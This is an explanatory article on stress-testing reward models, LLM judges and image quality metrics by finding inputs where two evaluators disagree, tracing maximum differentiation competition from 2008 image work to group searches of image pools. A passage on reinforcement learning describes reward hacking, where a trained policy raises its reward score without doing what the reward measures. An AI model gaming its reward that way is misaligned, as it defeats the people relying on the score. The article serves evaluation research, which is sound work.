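# Stress-testing reward models with inputs that make evaluators disagree

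## Learned evaluators and why fixed test sets leave them poorly tested

An evaluator is a model that scores or ranks items in place of a person. Engineers build evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive. Nobody can ask viewers about every frame of a compressed video, and a laboratory training a language model needs far more responses judged than people could read. One way to check an evaluator is to stress-test it by disagreement, which means finding inputs on which two evaluators give incompatible answers, then asking a person which was right. Vision scientists described this method for image quality in 2008, calling it maximum differentiation (MAD) competition, and researchers have since applied it to evaluators that grade text.

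The oldest of these evaluators is the image quality metric, a formula or trained model that predicts how good a picture looks to people. A full-reference metric takes in the distorted image together with the undistorted original, a reduced-reference metric has only partial information about the original, and a no-reference metric has the distorted image alone. The simplest full-reference metric is the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared difference between the two images over all $m$ pixels:

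$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots+(a_m-b_m)^2}{m}$$

Here $a_1$ is the value of the first pixel in the test image, $b_1$ is the value of the same pixel in the reference, and so on through the image. The formula is easy to compute but matches human vision poorly. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows seven altered copies of one photograph that differ drastically in quality to the eye, although each has an MSE of about 300. In one copy, every pixel is shifted by the same amount (about 17 grey levels out of 255), while others have blur, noise or JPEG compression.

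A reward model similarly takes a prompt and a response, both text, and returns a single number, higher for a better response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last word into a score. It learns how to score responses from human preferences or from another model's imitation of them.

An LLM judge is a language model that a written instruction turns into a grader. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, gave their judges a task description, the permitted labels with their meanings, and the question with the responses to compare; the judges returned a verdict and a probability for each label. Other judges also write out a rationale. Changing the task means rewriting the rubric, with no new training. The convenience has a price, about $12 per thousand judgments for GPT-6 at low reasoning effort. A judge's verdict can also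 depend on the order in which it reads the responses. JEV, a cheap commercial judge that outputs only a decision and its probabilities, reversed itself on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the researchers swapped the order. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot contradict itself in that way. (The border between the two kinds is loose: developers also train language models specifically to judge, call them generative reward models, and use their verdicts as rewards.)

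### From preference pairs to a score

The standard recipe for a reward model starts from pairs. For each prompt $x$ someone has compared two responses and marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

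Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})-r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)\right]$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. At a margin of zero, the model scores both responses equally and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 3 in favour of the chosen response lowers the loss to 0.05, while a margin of 3 the wrong way raises it to 3.05. Training therefore mostly corrects pairs that the model still gets wrong. Adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another need not mean that the first response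 is better. The loss also constrains scores only for responses in the training data, and the network has to extrapolate for all others.

Developers then use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning it does: the model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty usually holds the policy near its starting point $\pi_0$, so that training maximizes

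$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

where KL measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Both procedures search for high scores, so an evaluator's errors matter more than they would if its scores weren't used to select responses. If a score is true quality plus some error, the response with the highest of sixteen scores will tend to be both good and overrated by the reward model. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection over thousands of steps and can end in reward hacking, where the trained model raises its score without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

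### The usual test

Researchers normally test an evaluator by collecting human verdicts on a fixed set of items and reporting how well its output matches them. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes a widely used set for image metrics, the LIVE database. It contains 29 original photographs and 779 distorted versions, each made with one of five distortions: two forms of JPEG compression, white noise, blur and transmission errors. Between 20 and 25 people rated each image on a continuous scale, giving roughly 15,000 to 20,000 ratings. The database's makers standardized each rater's scores, then averaged them into a mean opinion score per image. A metric does well if its outputs correlate with those averages, or at least rank the images in the same order. By these criteria, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness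 and contrast, clearly beats mean squared error (MSE).

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first such benchmark for reward models. Each of its prompts comes with one chosen and one rejected response, and the reward model must score the chosen one higher, so random guessing would score 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* by Malik and colleagues, is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the evaluator must pick the one good response out of four, which lowers the random-guessing score to 25%. The last column below gives the scores of the best model in the original results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork.

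| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a constraint such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | An incorrect answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Mishandling a request related to harm | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 |
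| Ties | 102 | Any wrong answer, where several are right | 81.2 |

The average over the six domains was 84.1. Models that led the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the second. The labels are only partly human verdicts. Code checks the instruction-following constraints, and in the factuality domain a response counts as accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently reach the same judgment. A high score on that domain, which is a quarter of the benchmark, therefore partly reflects agreement with LLM judges.

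The first RewardBench is nearly saturated, with a top reported accuracy of 97.8% by mid-2025. RewardBench 2 still leaves room for improvement, though less than it did. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), an LLM judge using an automatically refined rubric scored 90.7 on it. The judge compared responses in pairs, in both orders, whereas the official test requires a choice among four, so this score may not be directly comparable with 84.1. With a small 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the same system scored only 26.9% on precise instruction following. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database lists RewardBench 2 results for 188 evaluators and marks the benchmark as not saturated.

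### What a good score leaves open

Wang and Simoncelli's objection to fixed test sets starts with the number of images needed to cover the space of possible images. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Splitting each dimension in half, say into darker and lighter than mid-grey, divides the space into regions called orthants, the general form of the four quadrants of a plane. With $N$ pixels there are $2^N$ orthants, so a test set with one image in each needs $2^N$ images. For ten pixels that is 1,024 images, more than LIVE contains. For a grey photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the number has nearly 79,000 digits. Text has the same problem, since a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{500}$ possibilities.

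Taken alone, the argument proves less than it seems to. Most of those orthants contain static that no camera would produce, and a random sample estimates an average equally well in any number of dimensions. The sampling error on a RewardBench 2 score of 84 is roughly two points either way, however long the responses are. But the sample can't reliably show how an evaluator scores rare inputs or inputs unlike those in the sample. If an evaluator badly overrates a kind of response that makes up one in a thousand, it loses a tenth of a point on the benchmark, while a policy that discovers that kind of response in training can produce it every time.

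Benchmark scores have predicted how well reward models choose among responses better than how well they train policies. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from an ordinary, unchanged model on seven other tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. Under PPO, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers produced worse ones because they were built on a different base model from the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a negative correlation, among top models, between RewardBench scores and the quality of the language models they trained. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy can predict training results poorly partly because it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, when some do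 no damage in training and a few do a lot. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by harm usually predicted training results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

Generative reward models have the same problem. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy learning from a specially trained judge rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. At the same step, a policy learning from the untrained version of the judge was rated 542. A single accuracy figure for the specially trained judge could not have predicted both the peak and the fall.

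Reward models can also overfit to public test sets. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists overfitting as a limit of fixed benchmarks, along with thin coverage and annotators from narrow groups. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) looks for overfitting in JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard reasoning questions. One part of JudgeBench tells the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which has no bearing on which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, then rescored five reward models from Skywork. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship, a variant trained on 40 million preference examples, fell from 80.5 to 66.9. The subset has only 154 questions, so the flagship's drop amounts to 21 questions, and Wang does not claim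 proof of contamination. Still, it is hard to see why removing the letters would lower the score of a model that had learned to recognize correct answers.

### Looking for the inputs that prove an evaluator wrong

Wang and Simoncelli proposed searching for the few inputs most likely to show that an evaluator is wrong, rather than trying to cover the whole input space. One clear counterexample weakens a claim of general reliability more than another thousand easy successes would strengthen it. Counterexamples are hard to find without already knowing the right answers, but a second evaluator helps.

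Take a question with one right answer, such as which of two solutions to an arithmetic problem is correct. If two evaluators answer differently, they cannot both be right, so at least one has made an error, and the tester knows this before any person has looked. The reasoning extends to rates. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the evaluators' error rates on a set of such questions and $d$ is the share on which they disagree, then

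$$d \le e_1 + e_2$$

and the worse of the two must err on at least $d/2$ of the questions. Two reward models that disagree on 20% of pairs cannot both be more than 90% accurate on them.

Disagreements are also the only items that can show which of two evaluators is more accurate. Where the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the item doesn't affect the comparison. If they differ on 80 questions out of 1,000, human verdicts on those 80 are enough to determine which is more accurate on all 1,000. Li and colleagues devoted part of their human evaluation to disputed items. On 69 disputed JudgeBench questions, people who did not know which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

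A disagreement between evaluators shows which is better only when there is a single right answer. RewardBench 2's Ties domain includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", and if one reward model slightly prefers "red" and another "green", the difference does not show which model is better. Many requests for advice or fiction are closer to that case than to arithmetic. Evaluators disagree when they differ about the order of two responses, or about whether there is any real difference between them, not when they merely give raw scores on different scales. A tester therefore wants pairs where at least one evaluator has a large margin and the adjudicator, the person or model whose verdict decides, can give a firm answer. Luo and colleagues note that a pair contributes little to the ranking when the adjudicator cannot choose.

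Agreement between evaluators, on the other hand, is weak evidence that they are right. Two reward models trained on similar data may both overrate long answers, and a search for disagreements will miss every pair of answers on which they both make that mistake. A model that is right when the two disagree may still fail on other inputs or when compared with a different model. Because the tester searches for inputs likely to expose failures, the number found does not estimate how often the evaluator fails on ordinary inputs. That estimate still requires a random sample, which is why Wang and Simoncelli offered their method as a complement to the conventional test.

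## 2008: Synthesizing images that two quality metrics score differently

MAD competition, which Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008, combines elements of two earlier practices. Statisticians had been choosing experiments to separate rival theories for more than forty years, and image researchers had been collecting pictures that had similar MSE scores but looked very different.

### Pictures with the same error

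In *Image Quality Assessment*, the paper that introduced SSIM, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) altered a photograph of boats in five ways. The copies differed greatly in quality, but all had an MSE of 210. SSIM, which is 1 for a perfect copy, was 0.99 for the copy with every pixel shifted by a constant and 0.69 for the JPEG-compressed copy.

In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) later traced such failures to assumptions built into the formula. MSE ignores where pixels lie, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves it unchanged. It also ignores the sign of an error. Adding 20 to every pixel makes the picture slightly brighter, while randomly adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from the others covers it with grain, but both changes give an MSE of 400.

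Making such examples by hand requires guessing which distortions will expose the metric's flaws. Wang and colleagues also described a way to automate this. They added noise to a small piece of the boat photograph until its MSE reached 2,500, then had a program alter the pixels to raise or lower SSIM while keeping MSE constant. The noisy image had an SSIM of 0.30. The best image the program found scored 0.93 and preserved the local structure of the boats very well. The worst scored −0.54, and some of its light and dark areas were reversed. This procedure was already half of MAD competition, the half that tests only MSE.

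### Experiments designed to separate theories

Suppose a chemist has two formulas for the speed of a reaction at concentration $x$ and can take only a few measurements. Only measurements at concentrations where the formulas disagree can help the chemist choose between them, just as only inputs on which two evaluators disagree can help us choose between the evaluators. According to Wiens (2009), *Robust discrimination designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 to take the next measurement where the squared difference between the two predictions, $(\eta_1(x)-\eta_2(x))^2$, is largest.

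Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, extended the idea to several models at once, recalculating after each experiment which conditions would discriminate best in the next. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, explain the calculation. It starts from the probability $p_i$ that each model is the true one, given the results so far, and from the entropy of those probabilities, $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is highest when all the models look equally likely and zero when one is certain. Box and Hill wanted the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy. The exact quantity involves a difficult integral, so they maximized an upper bound on it (Meeter and colleagues thought it odd to maximize an upper bound rather than a lower one). For two models the bound is

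$$D = p_1\,p_2\left[I_{12}+I_{21}\right]$$

where $I_{12}$ is the evidence that one observation should give for model 1 over model 2 if model 1 is true, and $I_{21}$ is the reverse. If the measurement noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and neither model has parameters left to fit, the bracket equals $(\eta_1(x)-\eta_2(x))^2/\sigma^2$. Box and Hill's rule then picks the same measurement as Hunter and Reiner's. The factor $p_1p_2$ multiplies every candidate equally, so the choice doesn't depend on earlier results, and the experimenter can work out the decisive measurement before taking any.

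Most real models do have parameters to fit, and refitting can hide a disagreement. Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975. They took one model, $\eta_1$, as true and looked for the set of measurements $\xi$ that maximizes

$$\min_{\theta}\int\left(\eta_1(x)-\eta_2(x,\theta)\right)^2 d\xi(x)$$

which is the gap that remains after the rival's parameters $\theta$ have taken their best-fitting values. Wiens works through a case with two curves that both rise steeply and then level off. Fitted to each other over the range from 0.1 to 5, they differ by less than 0.01 at $x=1$ and by about 0.04 at $x=0.3$. With both curves fully specified, the best plan is to take every measurement at 0.3.

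That plan relies on one of the two curves being correct. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, also note that the 1975 criterion is lopsided because it fixes one of the models as the truth. When Wiens allowed for both curves being slightly wrong, the best plan spread its 20 measurements over as many as ten values of $x$.

Choosing measurements this way can help a lot. In *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, DiMattina and Zhang (2013) describe a simulated nerve cell that adds its inputs and a rival model that multiplies them. After a first round of data, a standard statistical criterion picked the right model only about half the time. After 500 more stimuli chosen to separate the models, it picked the right one in 24 of 25 runs. Adding randomly chosen stimuli instead brought no improvement.

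DiMattina and Zhang discuss MAD competition alongside these designs, but image metrics can't be compared as directly as the chemist's formulas. Both formulas predict a speed, so one prediction can be subtracted from the other. An MSE of 300 and an SSIM of 0.7 are on different scales, and neither predicts a number that a viewer would report. Wang and Simoncelli avoid this problem by using only how each metric ranks images. They search for two images that one metric scores the same and the other scores as differently as possible. Replacing a metric with its square root or logarithm would not change which pair they are searching for.

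### A contest with two numbers

Their introductory example is a uniform square of luminance $L_2$ on a darker uniform background of luminance $L_1$. Two models predict how much contrast a person perceives between the square and the background. One uses the difference in luminance, $L_2-L_1$, and the other divides that difference by the background luminance to get $(L_2-L_1)/L_1$, called the ratio below.

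Suppose luminance runs from 1 to 100 and the starting stimulus is a square of luminance 40 on a background of 20, written (20, 40). The difference is 20, and the ratio of the difference to the background is 1. All the stimuli with a difference of 20 form a level set of the difference model, which is a straight line on a graph with axes $L_1$ and $L_2$. The line runs from (1, 21), with a ratio of 20, to (80, 100), with a ratio of 0.25. The difference model scores these two stimuli equally, while the ratio model scores them further apart than any other pair on the line.

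The roles can then be swapped. The stimuli with a ratio of 1 also form a line, with ends at (50, 100) and (1, 2), where the differences are 50 and 1.

A person then looks at each pair and picks the stimulus with more contrast. Wang and Simoncelli repeat the procedure from other starting points and count the choices. If viewers split close to 50–50, they see no consistent difference, which matches the equal scores one model gave the pair. If nearly everyone picks the same stimulus, that model is wrong.

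| (1, 21) against (80, 100) | (50, 100) against (1, 2) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear choice of (1, 21) | No clear choice | The difference model is wrong and the ratio model survives |
| No clear choice | Clear choice of (50, 100) | The ratio model is wrong and the difference model survives |
| Clear choice | Clear choice | Both models are wrong |
| No clear choice | No clear choice | These pairs refute neither model |

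A clear choice of (80, 100) over (1, 21) would alone refute both models, because the difference model scores the two pairs equally and the ratio model ranks them in the opposite order. Wang and Simoncelli use the example as an illustration and report no human answers for it. An evenly spaced grid of luminances could also test these two models, since there are only two numbers to vary. The search is useful when there are a quarter of a million numbers to vary.

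The defender is the metric that scores both images in a pair equally, and the attacker is the metric used to try to prove it wrong. *Stimulus Synthesis for Efficient Evaluation and Refinement of Perceptual Image Quality Metrics* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2004), which presented an earlier version of the method, explains why an attacker is necessary. The hardest test of a defender would be to compare the best-looking and worst-looking of all the images it gives a particular score, but nobody can find those two without viewing every image with that score. The attacker is used to select another pair instead. It need not be a good model of human vision, because people still decide whether the selected images differ in quality.

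### The two metrics

For the actual competition, Wang and Simoncelli chose MSE and SSIM. If each pixel is one coordinate, the images with a given MSE lie on a sphere centred on the reference image, because MSE depends only on the length of the error vector, not its direction.

SSIM works on small patches, here 8 by 8 pixels, and compares a patch $a$ of the test image with the patch $b$ in the same place in the reference:

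$$s(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average brightness of each patch, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of their pixels, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ (about 6.5 and 58.5 for ordinary 8-bit images) keep the fraction stable when a patch is very dark or very flat. The result is 1 only if the patches are identical, and is negative when light and dark are reversed.

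The two distortions with an MSE of 400 show how SSIM differs from squared error. Raising every pixel by 20 in a patch with an average brightness of 120 leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged, so the second factor is 1, and the brightness factor is 33,606.5/34,006.5, or 0.99. Adding or subtracting 20 at random instead barely changes the average but raises the variance by about 400. SSIM then drops to about 0.39 in a smooth patch whose variance was 100, but only to 0.91 in a rough patch whose variance was 2,000. This fits the fact that people notice grain on a cheek far more than in foliage. For the whole picture that Wang and Bovik distorted in these two ways, SSIM was 0.98 after the brightness shift and 0.40 after the random changes.

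A program slides the window across the image pixel by pixel and averages the patch scores. Standard SSIM weights all patches equally. The version in the 2008 contest gave more weight to high-variance patches, for a reason that dates from the 2004 trials.

### Moving along a level set

Wang and Simoncelli search for the most revealing images numerically because, unlike the grey squares, these images can't be worked out by hand. Each metric has a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Let $M_1$ be the defender, $M_2$ the attacker, $X$ the reference image and $Y_n$ the altered image after $n$ rounds. The search starts from $Y_0$, the reference plus random noise.

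1. Compute the gradient of each metric at the current image, $g_1$ for the defender and $g_2$ for the attacker.
2. Remove from $g_2$ the part that points along $g_1$:
$$g=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{g_1\cdot g_1}\,g_1$$
3. Take a small step in the remaining direction, $Y'=Y_n+\lambda g$, to raise the attacker's score, or the opposite step to lower it.
4. Compute the defender's gradient again at $Y'$ and move along it just far enough that $M_1(X,Y_{n+1})=M_1(X,Y_0)$.
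5. Repeat until the image hardly changes between rounds.

In a two-pixel image, if $g_1$ is (1, 1) and $g_2$ is (3, 1), the projection subtracts (2, 2) from $g_2$ and leaves (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same small amount doesn't change the defender's score to first order, but it raises the attacker's.

The correction in step 4 is necessary because level sets are usually curved. For MSE, a straight step from a point on the sphere ends slightly outside it. A step a tenth as long as the radius raises the MSE by 1%, from 1,024 to about 1,034, and a few hundred such steps without correction would ruin the comparison. Simple arithmetic brings the image back to the sphere for MSE. When SSIM is the defender, finding the right distance generally takes a small search.

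Four runs of the search, all starting from the same noisy image, produce four images. Two have the same MSE but the highest and lowest SSIM the search could find. The other two have the same SSIM but the lowest and highest MSE it could find.

Wang and Simoncelli derived SSIM's gradient by hand, which took most of an appendix. Software now computes such gradients automatically. plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*, the manual for a Python library that generates these images, reports that projecting one gradient out of the other works less well for metrics in general. The library instead minimizes a single sum that includes a penalty for any change in the defender's score. The user has to find the penalty's weight by trial and error. In the manual's example, a portrait of Marie Curie, the weights range from 1 to 1,000,000 across the four images.

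The same example shows roughly how much one metric can vary within a level set of the other. Measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, two versions of the portrait have an MSE of about 0.0015 and 0.0016, while their structural dissimilarity (1 minus SSIM) is 0.0015 in one and 0.356 in the other. When the dissimilarity is instead held near 0.24, the MSE ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0059. The version with high MSE has exaggerated local contrast, so Marie Curie's collar, which is two shades of grey in the original, becomes black and white.

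### What viewers chose

Wang and Simoncelli took 10 reference images and added starting noise to each at 10 levels, doubling the variance each time from 1 to 512. Each combination of image and noise level yielded one pair with equal MSE and one with equal SSIM, for 200 pairs in all. Five people, one of them an author, saw each pair twice in random order with the original beside it, and picked the higher-quality image with no time limit. This gave 2,000 answers, or 100 for each kind of pair at each noise level.

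At low noise levels viewers were guessing, because all four images looked the same as the original. As the noise grew, viewers found the pairs with equal MSE much easier to tell apart than the pairs with equal SSIM, and they agreed about which image was better. SSIM is therefore the better metric by the rules of the contest, and its advantage was largest at high noise levels.

The test also exposed a weakness in SSIM. In an example with a starting MSE of 1,024, twice the strongest noise in the experiment, Wang and Simoncelli show two images with the same SSIM. Both have obvious flaws, but one has damage concentrated in a few places where it is impossible to overlook, and it looks worse overall. The equal-MSE pair from the same starting image differs more in quality, with one very high-quality image and another that has lost much of the original's structure.

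For equal-SSIM pairs at high noise levels, the answers stayed closer to 50% on average, but the five viewers differed widely from one another. An average near 50% can mean that nobody saw a difference in quality, or that some viewers firmly preferred one image and others firmly preferred the other. SSIM's equal scores match every viewer's judgment only in the first case, since in the second they match the average but possibly no individual viewer. *Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2005), a set of slides from a conference talk, lists the choices for one such pair: one person picked the upper image both times, two picked the lower image both times, and two picked each image once. Five people tossing coins would produce something similar, because two tosses agree half the time. The variation over all 20 answers per person at each noise level is better evidence that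 tastes differed.

The study was small, with five viewers and ten photographs, and the talk listed a full experiment with more reference images as future work. The 2008 paper also reports ten images and five viewers. The large gap between the metrics at high noise levels probably doesn't depend on who the viewers were, but the sample is too small to support precise percentages.

SSIM's win was expected, since it already led on the LIVE database. According to the slides, MSE matched human ratings better than SSIM in only one of seven groups of images, those with white noise (a correlation of 0.987 against 0.971), and was furthest behind for blur (0.774 against 0.936). The contest was useful because it showed how badly each metric can fail. MSE has a correlation of at least 0.88 with human ratings in six of the seven groups, which seems respectable for such a crude formula. But a correlation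 measured on ordinary distortions would not reveal that images with the same MSE can range from excellent to barely recognizable.

### Why a failed search proves little

A defender's equal scores imply that any two images with that score look equally good. One pair that people can reliably tell apart in quality disproves this, however the pair was found. The search may have stopped at a local optimum (a point where every small change makes the attacker's score less extreme, although more extreme scores exist elsewhere), but the pair is still a counterexample, and a more thorough search could only have found a worse failure.

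If people cannot tell the two images apart, the defender may be right. Or the search may have got stuck before reaching a revealing pair, which is why Wang and Simoncelli don't read much into negative results. The attacker may also miss the same differences as the defender. Neither MSE nor SSIM has a term for what a picture shows. Damage to a face and equal damage to a patch of gravel with the same brightness and variance can leave both scores the same, so a contest between these two metrics has no tendency to produce that pair.

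Even a positive result is valid only if the viewers' preference is stronger than chance and the defender's scores are equal. In the Marie Curie example, the two "equal" MSE values differ by about 10%, and the image with the higher MSE has the lower SSIM, so MSE still ranks the pair correctly, though barely. Before publishing that pair as a refutation, a tester should raise the penalty to close the gap.

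When these conditions are met, the method requires few measurements. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* contrasts MAD competition's single visual experiment with the thousands of measurements that ordinary comparisons of vision models rely on. One experiment can be enough to show that a model fails, but trusting a model requires more evidence. Wang and Simoncelli list the inability to prove a model correct as the method's first limitation.

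### Costs, odd images and double failures

In 2008 they also listed computing time and the need for gradients as limitations. Computing time is less of a concern now. The plenoptic manual shows 200 rounds on a small grey image taking about 20 seconds. The need for gradients remains a problem because some metrics don't have usable ones. From 2016 on, researchers avoided it by searching large pools of existing images for revealing pairs, which requires only scores.

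They also concede that the synthesized images can be highly unnatural, and a defender of SSIM could object that no camera or compression program produces such pictures and that the metric was never meant for them. In the 2004 version of the method, if a metric is only for compressed images, the tester can confine the search to images that compression could produce, so any failure found is one that the metric's users might meet. It is also risky to assume that natural images contain everything that matters. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, argue that databases of natural images very likely under-represent some basic visual phenomena because the space of images is so large, and they urge caution in fitting vision models to such data. For psychological experiments, *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends taking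 strange-looking optimal designs seriously, because they may expose a subtle difference between theories or an error in how someone specified a model. A failure on a bizarre image may still not matter in practice, so the tester has to say which images the metric is supposed to handle, preferably before looking at the results.

In the last case Wang and Simoncelli list, each metric can be used to refute the other, so there is no clear winner. The statistical designs of the 1960s and 1970s did not allow for this outcome because they assumed that one of the candidates was true. Later work on controversial stimuli allowed for it in a different way, using single inputs to which two models give confident, incompatible answers. Wang and Simoncelli consider even a double failure useful because the images show what each metric fails to capture.

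Wang and Simoncelli's own 2004 trials were such a case. With standard SSIM, which weights all patches equally, some of the synthesized images had severe damage in a few places but tolerable average quality elsewhere. They responded by weighting each patch by its variance and repeating the contest. Judging by eye, they found that for equal SSIM, the images with low MSE were not obviously better than those with high MSE, and were sometimes arguably worse. The SSIM that beat MSE in 2008 used a logarithmic variant of this weighting. Because contests against MSE had already helped to repair that version, its win does not automatically extend to the equally weighted SSIM.

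## 2016 to 2021: Searching large image pools for the pairs that separate many metrics

Wang and Simoncelli's search needs gradients and compares only two metrics at a time. By the mid-2010s there were dozens of image quality metrics, and few had gradients that were easy to compute. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2016) kept the rules of the 2008 contest but searched a large pool of existing images for pairs that separate the metrics. The method, gMAD, uses only each metric's scores, so a tester can include a metric without knowing how it works. The selected images are as realistic as those the tester puts in the pool.

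### Sorting instead of synthesizing

*Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, sets out the procedure:

1. Run every metric on every image in the pool.
2. Choose one metric as the defender and sort the images into bins by its scores, so that the images in a bin all have about the same score.
3. Choose another metric as the attacker. In each bin, take the image with the attacker's highest score and the image with its lowest.
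4. Repeat with every other metric as the attacker, and then with every metric in turn as the defender.
5. Show each pair to people and ask which image is better.

Bins replace level sets because two images in a finite pool rarely have exactly the same score. Two images in one bin can differ by up to the bin's width on the defender's scale, so the defender may rank them correctly and still lose. Ma and colleagues made each bin one standard deviation of the LIVE ratings wide. Later experimenters used narrower bins or subtracted the difference between the defender's two scores when choosing pairs.

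One of their contests compared SSIM with MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM to the picture at several resolutions. All scores were on a common scale from 0 to 100. MS-SSIM scored two images 30 each, while SSIM scored them 53 and 13. The two looked about equally good, so the pair did not refute MS-SSIM. SSIM scored two other images 30 each, while MS-SSIM scored them 78 and 13. Those two differed drastically in quality, which refuted SSIM.

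The two images in a pair can show different scenes. A viewer may have to decide whether a blurred photo of a church looks worse than a noisy photo of a beetle, which is harder than comparing two versions of one photo. It is also a broader test, because it covers whether a metric's scores mean the same thing across scenes.

### Why a bigger pool needs no more human judgments

With $M$ metrics and $K$ bins per defender, each metric defends against $M-1$ attackers in $K$ bins, so people judge

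$$M(M-1)K$$

pairs. The size of the pool does not appear in the formula. A larger pool gives the computer more images to score, but each attacker still contributes one pair per bin. Adding images to a bin can only widen the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest scores there, so the test gets harder for the defender at no cost in human time.

Ma and colleagues did this on a larger scale with streaming video. They combined short segments of varying quality with pauses of varying length to make 37,968,750 clips, then compared three models that predict viewer satisfaction. The comparison needed 18 pairs of clips, and each of 30 people finished in about 20 minutes. In one pair, a model had given similar scores to a clip that played smoothly and one that stalled several times.

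The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of metrics. Sixteen metrics and six bins make 1,440 pairs, and a seventeenth metric adds 192. Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026) compared 73 metrics in *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, which would make 31,536 pairs with six bins. They ran their gMAD contest on images that already had published opinion scores, which avoids collecting new judgments but limits the pool to those images.

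### Aggressiveness and resistance

To turn the judgments into a ranking, Ma and colleagues measure separately how well each metric attacks and how well it defends. Let $\bar q_{ijk}$ be the viewers' average preference, from −1 to 1, for the image that attacker $i$ scored highest over the image it scored lowest, in bin $k$ of defender $j$. A value near 1 means that viewers clearly agreed with the attacker. Near 0, they saw little difference on average, as the defender's scores implied. A negative value means that they preferred the image with the attacker's lower score. If the bin holds $w_{jk}$ images, the aggressiveness of $i$ against $j$ is

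$$a_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\,\bar q_{ijk}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}$$

and the resistance of $j$ to $i$ is

$$r_{ji}=\frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\left(1-|\bar q_{ijk}|\right)}{\sum_k w_{jk}}$$

Suppose a defender has 30,000 images in one bin and 10,000 in another, and the average preferences are 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. The attacker's aggressiveness is then 0.65 and the defender's resistance is 0.35. If the second preference were −0.2, aggressiveness would fall to 0.55, because the attacker would have ranked that pair backwards. Resistance would stay at 0.35, because viewers would still see a difference between images the defender scored equally.

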